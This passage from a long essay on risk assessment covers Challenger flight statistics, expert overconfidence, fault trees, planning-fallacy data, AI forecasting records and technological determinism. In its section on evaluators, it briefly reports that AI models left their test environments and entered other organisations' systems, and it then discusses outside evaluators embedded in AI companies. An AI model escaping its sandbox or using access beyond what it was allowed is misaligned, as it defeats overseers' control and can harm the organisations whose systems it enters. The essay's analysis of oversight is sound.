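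The same record can also provide an upper limit on the risk. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of 24 safe flights would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was still compatible with a risk of nearly 12% per flight. After a long run of n successes, the upper bound on that risk is close to 3/n, so NASA would have needed about 300,000 consecutive safe flights to support a figure of 1 in 100,000 from its record alone.

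A single loss is far more informative, because it is 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 as at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. After Challenger, the whole record favoured the engineers' figure by about 786 to 1. Even a person who had started 99% sure of the managers' figure, and considered only these two figures, should then have been only about 11% sure of it.

The space shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The loss rate was 1.5%, or about 1 in 67, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 5%. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

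These calculations assume that flights were alike and independent, which was not true. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and even before that the erosion varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood. Suppose a booster never fails in warm weather but has a 10% chance of failing in the cold, and one launch in ten is cold. The average risk is 1 in 100, but you could not learn from 24 warm launches how the booster will behave on a cold day. Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had warned about the temperature but, as Columbia Magazine recounts, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers that the launch was unsafe. The managers in effect required proof of danger, even though the lack of data on cold launches was a reason to doubt that this one was safe.

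Counting only safe returns also leaves out the most useful evidence. Feynman argues that if the probability of failure is not tiny, troubles and near failures will appear long before a catastrophe. They had appeared on the shuttle's flights. The 24 safe returns favoured the managers' figure by only 1.27 to 1. If eroded seals were even 1.3 times as likely on a dangerous shuttle as on a safe one, finding them would have outweighed all 24 returns.

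### Experts' error bars

Experts are often overconfident even when they have little to gain from it, so the pressure on NASA's managers to keep a schedule and defend a budget may not fully explain their confidence.

In the 1970s, as Slovic and colleagues recount, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had an independent 50% chance, all seven would miss only once in 128 such tests. However, the engineers all judged the same embankment, and an oddity in its clay could have misled them all, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than those odds suggest.

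Studies with many more questions found similar results. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, 20–50% of true values fall outside them. In experiments that Alpert and Raiffa reported in 1969, people's 50% ranges contained the true value about a third of the time. A post on a statistics blog, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), calculates a correction. If errors follow a normal distribution, a range that is right 33% of the time extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the estimate, and one that is right 50% of the time extends 0.67, so making people's ranges about one and a half times as wide would correct them. But someone who already knows about overconfidence may have widened the range before applying the correction, and could then make it too wide.

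Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv compared information technology professionals with students on questions about the industry and about the students' university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but they must also have been narrower, which cancelled the advantage. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* found a clearer benefit from expertise in a survey about COVID-19. Experts' 75% ranges contained fewer than half of the actual outcomes on average, but non-experts did worse.

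Physicists measuring the constants of nature are a harder test, because they spend much of their effort estimating their own errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements with newer ones and counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. If the old error bars were right, this would happen about 2% of the time, but it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the data. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes their graph of speed-of-light measurements, which cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away.

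Henrion and Fischhoff found one exception, the measured ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. This ratio should equal exactly 1 if the instruments are properly calibrated. Physicists' results were so close to 1 that such agreement would occur by chance only once in 200 times. Jeng concludes that the experimenters, who knew the right answer, had somehow biased their measurements or calculations towards it.

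Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended this kind of check to 41,000 measurements from medicine, physics and other fields. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted those that differed by more than five times their combined standard uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed, about 0.00006% of pairs would differ by that much. The actual figure was 7.8% for physical constants and 2% for medical research. One reason is that researchers can allow only for sources of error they have thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, a particle accelerator, nobody suspected that stray current from a local electric railway was running through its vacuum pipe and disturbing measurements of the Z⁰ boson's mass.

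Today's scientists may make such mistakes too. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024), which reviews decades of measurements of how fast the universe is expanding, points out that specialists in the 1970s were probably as sure of their error bars as today's specialists are.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Narrow error bars are especially dangerous when analysts feed them into a larger calculation, because the result looks more objective than the judgements behind it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1975, is the standard example. It used fault trees to estimate the probability that a reactor's core would melt. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts then combine the probabilities of those failures to calculate the probability of the accident.

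Slovic and colleagues note that the analysts set their confidence bounds using the same procedure that had produced severe overconfidence in psychological experiments. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study in 1978, praised its advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated", although it could not say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across stages of the calculation. Understated error bands do not show whether the central estimate is too low or too high.

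A fault tree can also be incomplete. According to the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), an address to geotechnical engineers, the study's analysis did not at that time include earthquakes. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed that people are poor at noticing such gaps, using a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief should have attributed 46.8% to that category to cover the missing causes, but their figure was only double that of the first group. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better.

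Doubt about the calculation itself can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose a shuttle manager calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 but admits a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and that the engineers' 1 in 100 is right. His overall estimate should be

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times his calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. To keep his overall estimate near 1 in 100,000, he would have to be far more than 99.9% sure that his engineers were mistaken.

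Jasanoff calls predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" when people use them to show that a hazard is under control despite great uncertainty. She objects that such methods focus on what experts already know, make political choices look technical, and make it hard to take account of challenges from outside their assumptions. Her "technologies of humility" would add four questions: how experts have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how society can learn from experience. Asking these questions might have led someone to ask earlier why earthquakes were missing, although it would not have given the Lewis Committee better data on valves and pumps.

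Refusing to calculate risk can be worse, however. The reviewers could criticise the Reactor Safety Study because its analysts had written down their assumptions. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that engineers usually calculated no failure probability for a new dam, even though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction. NASA's preference for "engineering judgment" also gave outsiders no calculation to check.

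### Routine, hindsight and earned confidence

Feynman compares the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises her main finding that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and that the decision to launch was a mistake that grew out of organisational routine.

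If she is right, arrogance explains little of what happened. Hubris in the sense used here still explains a good deal, because people can overestimate how well they understand a seal while behaving modestly and following every procedure. The remedy is different, however, because replacing arrogant managers would not have helped much if their successors had inherited the same reviews and the same shifting standard.

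Another reply is that warning signs look clearer after an accident than they did before it. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth accepted that it is reasonable to revise some beliefs after learning an outcome. A person who draws a blue ball from an urn whose contents she doesn't know should raise her estimate of the share of blue balls. But they suspected that in real life people often stop finding the outcome surprising and feel that they knew it all along. Accident investigators also look hardest at the part that failed, and may never read equally worrying memos about parts that kept working.

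Hindsight may have affected some of Feynman's evidence, because he gathered the engineers' estimates after the accident, when they had good reason to remember their doubts. But he also examined the main engines and the flight software, which had not caused the accident. He found that standards had slipped in the engines much as they had in the boosters, but not in the software. If hindsight alone explained his findings, he would probably have found decline in the software too.

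The shuttle software also shows that confidence can be justified. NASA's programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections, and then the whole system. A separate group then tested the finished program adversarially, as if they were the customer. This group had found only about six errors, and NASA treated each as very serious and investigated how it had arisen. Even here, success was beginning to weaken the safeguard, and managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman urged NASA to resist this.

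Civil aviation has a far larger record to justify its confidence. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so in less than a week they complete the 300,000 flights that NASA would have needed. Investigators study crashes and near misses, manufacturers and regulators correct the faults across whole fleets, and within months airlines have flown enough to show whether a correction worked. Frequent feedback seems to help individual judgement too. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who regularly learn how their predictions turned out, show little or no overconfidence. A long record is therefore a good reason for confidence when failures happen often enough to be counted and people act on them.

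### Evaluators inside AI companies

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, Reuters recounted that December. Even if such an event does little damage, it is evidence about the margin of safety, as O-ring erosion was on the shuttle flights that returned. The risk Vaughan describes is that, at the next review, a company will start to regard such events as normal instead of restoring its original standard.

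Both companies have since placed outside evaluators inside their organisations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

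These arrangements can correct some of what went wrong at NASA. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders. An evaluator who does not depend on the company's release schedule is better placed to compare a warning sign with the original standard, as NASA's independent software testers did. Employee-like access can also reveal near misses that would never appear in a test of the finished model. If evaluators publish what they find, it will be harder for a company to lower a standard unnoticed.

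Outside evaluators are less able to correct overconfidence that experts share. The seven geotechnical engineers had no commercial interest in the embankment, yet all seven were wrong. Agreeing on the scope of an evaluation can have the same effect as the incomplete fault tree, because evaluators may pay too little attention to hazards left off the list. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to accept the company's standards as their own, which is a reason to rotate them.

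Evaluators also cannot create a long record where none exists. If they run 300 independent trials and nothing goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1% per trial. If people then use the model a million times under the same conditions, that bound allows up to 10,000 failures. Real conditions will differ from the tests, and the next model may behave differently from this one. The assumption behind the shuttle arithmetic is therefore even less secure for AI.

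Finally, access and a right to publish do not give evaluators the power to stop a release, let alone set the pace of the whole industry, which was the aim of the calls for a slowdown in 2026. NASA's managers had heard the engineers' warning about the cold before they launched Challenger. An evaluator can make such a warning public, but someone with the authority to delay a release still has to act on it.

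## How optimistic forecasts enter risk estimates

NASA's managers had a record of 24 flights, which they misread. Someone who judges a technology before it is built has no such record, so much of the risk estimate is a forecast of when the technology will work, how much good it will do, what it will cost and when someone will have dealt with its dangers. Optimism enters these forecasts in two main ways. A planner may imagine the project going well and neglect how similar projects went, or a promoter may make a promise to win funds, which other people later treat as a fact in their own plans.

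### The view from inside a project

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the first route in the 1970s and called it the planning fallacy. People tend to predict how long a task will take by picturing its steps (the "inside view"), and those steps seldom include setbacks such as an illness or a late supplier. Few people ask unprompted how long such tasks usually take (the "outside view").

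In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students who were writing honours theses when they would finish. The average forecast was 33.9 days. When the researchers told them to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, the average rose to 48.6 days. The students took 55.5 days on average, so even the pessimistic forecast was too short.

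A related bias appears when people compare their own prospects with other people's. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Some of them may have been right, but a whole class cannot have better prospects than its own average.

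Weinstein suspected that students thought of their own advantages and forgot that their classmates had advantages too. In a second study, he had students list the factors that affected their chances and showed the lists to another group. That group became less optimistic, although some of the bias remained.

Later psychologists have questioned how general this bias is. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found that people think they are more likely than others to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones. This makes them optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common ones.

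Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note*, showed that unbiased people can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. Suppose 5 students in a class of 100 will get a disease, and everybody knows from a perfect test who they are. The average risk is 5%. On a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), the 95 healthy students might answer −1 and the other five +3. Their average is

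(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

so the class looks optimistic although every student is right about being above or below average. A serious accident is a rare misfortune, which is where Kruger and Burrus did find optimism, but it is also where this statistical effect is strongest. Comparing forecasts with results, as in the thesis study, avoids the difficulty.

### What large projects cost and deliver

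The largest such comparison, Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. It divides the actual costs and benefits by the forecasts that planners had made when they decided to build, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

| Type of project | Actual ÷ forecast cost (projects) | Actual ÷ forecast benefit (projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) |
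| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) |
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) |

Railways cost 40% more than planners had forecast and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Dams had the largest average cost overrun, at 96% in the article's table and 85% in its text. The article measures benefits by use in the first year or soon after, which could be unfair to projects that start slowly. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that most disappointing projects never catch up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers that planners had forecast for its first year.

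The two errors multiply. If planners promise £2 of benefit for every £1 a railway costs, and it performs like the average railway, the real ratio is

2 × 0.66 / 1.40 ≈ 0.94

and the country would have done better not to build it. This is a rough figure, since the two averages come from overlapping but different sets of projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester say that planners typically overestimate the ratio by 50–200%, although dividing their own averages for roads gives only about 29%.

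Planners often err in the same direction, and the cause may be optimism or deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a chief executive who blamed the overrun on a high-speed railway on delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They answered that all three are normal on such projects and that the real cause was his optimism about them, unless he had understated them on purpose. Planners who compete for public money have a motive to do that, and no one can tell from the figures alone whether they made an honest error or lied.

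Costs can also overrun when forecasters are neither optimistic nor dishonest. If ten honest teams each estimate the cost of a different railway, and all ten railways would actually cost the same, a government that builds the one with the lowest estimate has probably picked the team that underestimated the most. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this kind of selection probably affects their data, because only railways that get built have a final cost to record.

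The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could be a blessing, because planners also underestimate what they will gain by overcoming them. This happened with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefit. But in about 80% of the projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

A forecast of benefits affects a decision about danger even when the estimate of the danger is perfect. Under the rule in the first section, precaution has the smaller expected loss when the probability of harm exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the benefit people would forgo and M is the loss from a missed hazard. If M is 99 times the forecast benefit, the threshold is 1%. If the real benefit turns out to be 66% of the forecast, as it did for the average railway, the threshold should have been about 0.66%. A regulator who relied on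 the forecast would wrongly allow a technology with a 0.8% chance of disaster.

### Correcting a forecast with past cases

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. An analyst collects similar completed projects, works out how far each missed its forecast, and uses the distribution of those errors to adjust the new forecast. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003.

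The consultancy Oxford Global Projects calculated new adjustments for British transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The report's reference class for railways contains 355 projects. Compared with the estimate at the final business case, the median cost overrun was 19% and the mean was 30%, and 80% of the projects overran by 60% or less.

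| What the budget is for | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of being enough | 19% | £1.19 billion |
| Weighing average cost against benefit | 30% | £1.30 billion |
| An 80% chance of being enough | 60% | £1.60 billion |

A conventional allowance of 10% would raise the cost estimate to only £1.10 billion. The benefits need correcting too. If the team forecasts benefits of £1.8 billion, applying the mean shortfall for railways of 25% reduces them to £1.35 billion. With both corrections, the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 1.8 to about 1.04, so the railway is only just worth building.

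If the team made its estimate at the earliest stage of planning, it would need £2.21 billion to be 80% confident of staying within budget, and still £1.19 billion for an even chance. Years of planning evidently remove some of the worst surprises but leave the typical estimate just as optimistic. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners become attached to their first estimate and adjust it too little.

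Unlike a list of hazards, a reference class includes the effects of causes that nobody thought of. The students who failed to notice missing branches in a fault tree would have done better to begin with how often cars fail to start. A reference class can also reveal dangers in the tail of a distribution. Among 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was zero, so a planner who looked up the typical project would have found that it kept to its budget. Yet the mean overrun was 42%, even after the analysts excluded the most extreme results at both ends.

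The estimate depends, however, on which past projects make up the reference class. The Department for Transport's 2004 guidance, which used 46 rail projects, set the uplifts at 40% and 57%, compared with 19% and 60% in the newer figures. Under the 2004 guidance, the same railway would have needed £1.40 billion for an even chance, £210 million more. When a technology has no close precedents, the choice of class can affect the estimate more than anything the analyst does afterwards.

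Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on large British projects fell from 38% before Britain adopted the method to 5% afterwards. Britain beat its target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%. The American comparison helps separate the method's effect from that of better construction techniques, which could have reduced overruns in both countries. But Britain had discarded its records of the older projects, so Park had to take the 38% from an earlier Treasury review.

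Much of that fall could come from the larger budgets alone. If a railway's base estimate is £1 billion and it ends up costing £1.38 billion, the overrun is 38%. If officials had raised the budget to £1.31 billion at the start, the overrun would have been about 5%, even though the railway would have cost the same to build. The larger budget would have given whoever approved the railway a more accurate idea of its final cost, which is the method's purpose.

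Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method would work on planners who mislead on purpose. Flyvbjerg, who brought it into planning, expected little from it where politics was the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman thought it would still help if an independent body did the checking, because it relies directly on past results and so bypasses the planners' motives. Park's results favour Kahneman's view, though not decisively. Planners who expect an uplift can lower their first estimate to cancel it, and managers who have a generous reserve may spend it. Oxford Global Projects found several studies in which the method beat conventional estimates, including one of 420 buildings in Turkey. However, it sells such forecasts, and its *Rail Needs' Assessment Reference Class Forecast* (2020) warns that they "do not guarantee accuracy".

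### From promise to assumption

The second route begins with the need for money, because investors have to support a new technology before anyone can show that it is useful. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises about the future keep them investing. The sociology of expectations studies what such promises make people do. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) makes the central claim that people convert promises into requirements.

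Computer chips show how a forecast can become a planning assumption. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers adopted the prediction as a target, and their suppliers then had to deliver new equipment by the dates it implied. Software companies designed programs for chips that did not exist yet. By then, people who had never examined Moore's reasons were making plans that assumed he was right.

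Moore's prediction held for decades, partly because so many companies worked to make it hold. Scholars call such expectations "performative" because picturing a future leads people to take actions, such as investing, that help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a technology seem necessary and coordinate the many people whose work it needs. An extravagant promise may therefore be less wrong than it first seemed.

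Most promises about new technology do not turn out like Moore's. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype about new fields often far exceeds what follows. People do not always learn from failure to discount the next promise. A Delft scholar's blog post, *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), points out that promoters blame failure on too little money, too many laws or a society that was not ready. Because of these excuses, people hardly count a failed project against the technology, and nobody adds it to a reference class.

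Optimistic forecasts become dangerous when they promise a remedy. In the 2000s and 2010s, climate modellers began to include technologies that would remove carbon dioxide from the air, mainly by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the gas. Kevin Anderson's *Duality in climate science* (2015) reported that, of 400 published scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping global warming to 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale use of such technologies, which hardly anyone had yet built. The modellers could fairly answer that scenarios explore what is possible and are not predictions. But a government that took its emissions target from one of those 344 scenarios was relying on these technologies, whether or not its ministers knew that.

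Promises about a product or a remedy can attract money and engineers, which makes the promised result more likely. Promises about a remedy may also persuade other people that they don't need to act.

### When the danger arrives before the remedy

Optimism about what a technology will do differs from optimism that someone will fix its dangers in time. A person who expects a powerful technology to arrive soon and a remedy to arrive late will estimate the risk as high. Another person may estimate it as low because she trusts the remedy, or because she doubts that the technology will ever work. Such doubt is easy to overlook as a source of complacency because the doubter sounds like a sceptic.

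Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability in ten years and a safeguard against it in eight, which leaves a margin of two years. No reference class exists for such safeguards, but railway projects give an idea of how fragile that margin is. Their median delay was 20% of the planned time, and one project in five was more than 61% late. A 20% delay would push the safeguard to 9.6 years, just before the capability, and a 61% delay would push it to almost 13 years, leaving nearly three years without protection. If the capability came after five years instead of ten, even a safeguard that arrived on schedule would be three years late.

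The effect of doubt is just as easy to calculate. The probability of a particular harm by a given date is

P(harm) = P(capability arrives) × P(harm, if it arrives)

An assessor who thinks a capability has a 2% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing harm if it does, will put the risk at 0.2%. If the capability does arrive, the risk is 10%, or 50 times as high, even though the assessor was right about how dangerous it would be. Doubt can also make the estimate too high, if the capability would have protected people.

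### Predictions about AI, too early and too late

Some early forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, about 29 years after their deadline. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Anyone who believed Simon's forecast would have had reason to prepare for the end of human employment by 1985.

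These predictions became a standard argument for discounting later ones. The argument is a form of reference-class forecasting, and it worked well for a long time. But people who applied it to mathematics in the 2020s would have badly underestimated progress, at a time when even professional forecasters expected less than occurred.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of difficult school-competition problems on which the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament mainly about long-run dangers such as human extinction. The institute also asked participants how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical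 Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, gave this a 2.3% chance, and experts in AI gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025.

The two forecasts that underestimated progress are weaker evidence than they seem. Both concern mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer automatically, and a critic who picks the field after seeing the results can always find a bad forecast. Some forecasts in other fields overestimated progress. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, and it had none. The mathematical record is good evidence against treating slow progress as the safe assumption, but it does not justify predicting earlier dates in every other field.

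It also shows where the old reference class went wrong. Simon and Minsky were guessing about machines for which nobody had a design or a measure of progress. By 2021, forecasters had scores from successive models and could see that developers were rapidly increasing their spending on training. Recent gains on similar tests were a closer comparison than the hopes of the 1960s, although those gains could have stopped without warning. When two reasonable reference classes give very different dates, a risk assessor should calculate the risk under both instead of choosing the one that feels more sober.

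### The expected technical fix

Many people who accept that a technology is dangerous expect more technology to deal with the danger. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for this expectation in 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by seven leading AI executives and investors, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Marc Andreessen. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems.

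Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and each response to a concern about AI. He then gave every text a score per 1,000 words. For example, proposing a technical solution added two points for the doctrine, and a non-technical one added two against it.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledges a risk and then answers it in a way that favours technology. The exception, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledges no risks. Pérez-Urbina worries that readers who see this sequence often enough will come to regard a technical answer as the natural one and stop considering others.

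The study is evidence about how executives argue, but it leaves open whether their remedies will work. It counted an answer as favouring technology if it proposed a technical fix, justified the risk by its benefits or dismissed the risk. The executives also differed in their views. Mustafa Suleyman called for legal, cultural and political controls on AI alongside technical ones, and a 2023 speech by Amodei scored strongly against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself and had no comparison group, such as drug industry executives or critics of AI, who might also respond to a problem with their preferred solution. Most importantly, he scored a rebuttal as support for the doctrine whether or not it was correct.

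Defenders of optimistic forecasts can reply that technical fixes have often worked. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years. Carmakers protested that they could not do it in time. Catalytic converters, which turn most of these gases into less harmful ones, appeared on most new American cars in the 1975 model year. Carmakers took several more years to meet the full standards, but the US Environmental Protection Agency now estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. A risk assessor who had refused to assume any technical fix would have been far too pessimistic about city air.

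American companies built nuclear reactors expecting that someone would find a permanent place for the spent fuel. In 1982 Congress required the Department of Energy to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998. The department still has no permanent repository, and around 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain in storage, mostly at the power plants. Nevada fought the site that Congress had chosen there, and the federal government abandoned it in 2010. Engineering was not the main obstacle, since Finland has built a deep repository for its own fuel.

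Both remedies were technically possible, so feasibility alone was a poor guide to whether they would arrive in time. Carmakers faced a legal limit on exhaust emissions, inspectors could test a car in minutes, and the improvement spread as new models came out each year. The waste repository needed one community to accept a burden for everyone else, and power companies could keep running their reactors without it. Anyone relying on a future fix, for AI or anything else, should therefore ask who has to supply it and what happens to them if they are late.

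The answer can go into the estimate as a probability. Suppose that a hazard would kill 1,000 people without a fix and 100 with one, and that the fix has a 60% chance of arriving in time. The expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 460

An assessor who ignores the fix will say 1,000, and one who takes it for granted will say 100.

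## How belief in inevitability removes options

Even an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong decision if the best option is missing from the assessment. Determinism removes options because banning, postponing or redesigning a technology seems pointless if it is bound to come. That leaves a government with adapting to the technology or, if a rival is also working on it, trying to build it first.

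An official who believes a technology is inevitable may consider only whether to prepare for it or try to build it first. If she then learns that it is twice as dangerous as she thought, she may spend more on preparation or try harder to win the race, but she will not reconsider the project. A pessimist who believes the technology is inevitable can therefore end up supporting the same project as an enthusiastic investor.

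### Four kinds of determinism

People who call a technology inevitable may be making quite different claims. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, distinguishes four kinds of determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008):

- justificatory determinism, which people use to defend a decision, as when an employer explains that new software makes redundancies unavoidable;
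- descriptive determinism, which scholars notice in other people's words and actions and reject as an explanation, usually without asking why it persists;
- methodological determinism, a way of doing research in which a historian starts from the technology a society had and works out what it changed;
- normative determinism, the worry that technology has escaped political control because societies let efficiency override their other values.

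Justificatory determinism is the kind most likely to remove options, because the person who uses it has usually already chosen one. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) describes how leaders of high-tech companies publicly justified mergers by invoking the inevitability of technology, although the mergers were decisions that someone could have rejected. Methodological determinism is less likely to remove options, because a historian can use it without believing that anyone was powerless to stop the steam engine.

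Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that determinism is convenient for whoever holds power over technological choices (University of Sussex, *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, 2026). They are probably right, but determinism could still be true, and judging it requires evidence about whether competition really does force a technology on everyone.

### What competition selects

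Allan Dafoe, who defends a moderate determinism based on competition, told 80,000 Hours that scholars disagree about determinism partly because they study history at different scales. Sociologists who watched engineers at work saw dead ends and rival visions, and concluded that nobody could have known in advance what the bicycle would look like. Scholars who compared whole civilisations saw transport get faster and materials get stronger over the centuries, whatever particular people wanted. Most historians agree with the sociologists. Smith (1994) writes in *Does Technology Drive History?* that those who have carefully studied the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control.

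Dafoe thinks both groups can be right. Stones thrown into the sea make real waves, and the Moon still moves the tide.

He explains the tide by selection. A society can use whatever technology it likes as long as it can support and defend itself. If a neighbour adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the society must eventually do the same or lose resources to that neighbour. Milner and Solstad make a related argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. Countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, so stronger competition makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption.

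Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. In his account, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Later historians have shown that farmers kept many guns to drive off wild animals, so Japan never forgot firearms completely. But it did fall far behind in military technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. About 15 years later Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

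Perry's arrival supports determinism over centuries, but Japan's choice lasted for more than two hundred years, which counts against determinism over decades. Japan had this freedom partly because the sea made it hard to invade, and a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. His theory therefore applies most strongly to technologies that give a large advantage, among rivals close enough to use it against each other, over a long period.

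Timing matters in his account of AI too. Researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was likely to find out how well the methods worked. If so, nobody could have moved the breakthrough by much, but a risk assessor may care a great deal about a change of two or three years.

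Dafoe also has doubts about the option of building something else. He likes the idea of developing protective technologies early, and points out that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. Choosing between whole paths of development is harder, because someone would have to find two workable paths, when investors struggle to find one, and then foresee the consequences of each. These are good reasons to give the option a low chance of success, but an assessor can only estimate that chance if she has listed the option.

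### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers of a dangerous technology often express determinism as the replaceability argument, on which abstaining achieves nothing because someone else will build the technology. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. If we do not build the technology, someone else will.
2. They will have it about as soon as we would have.
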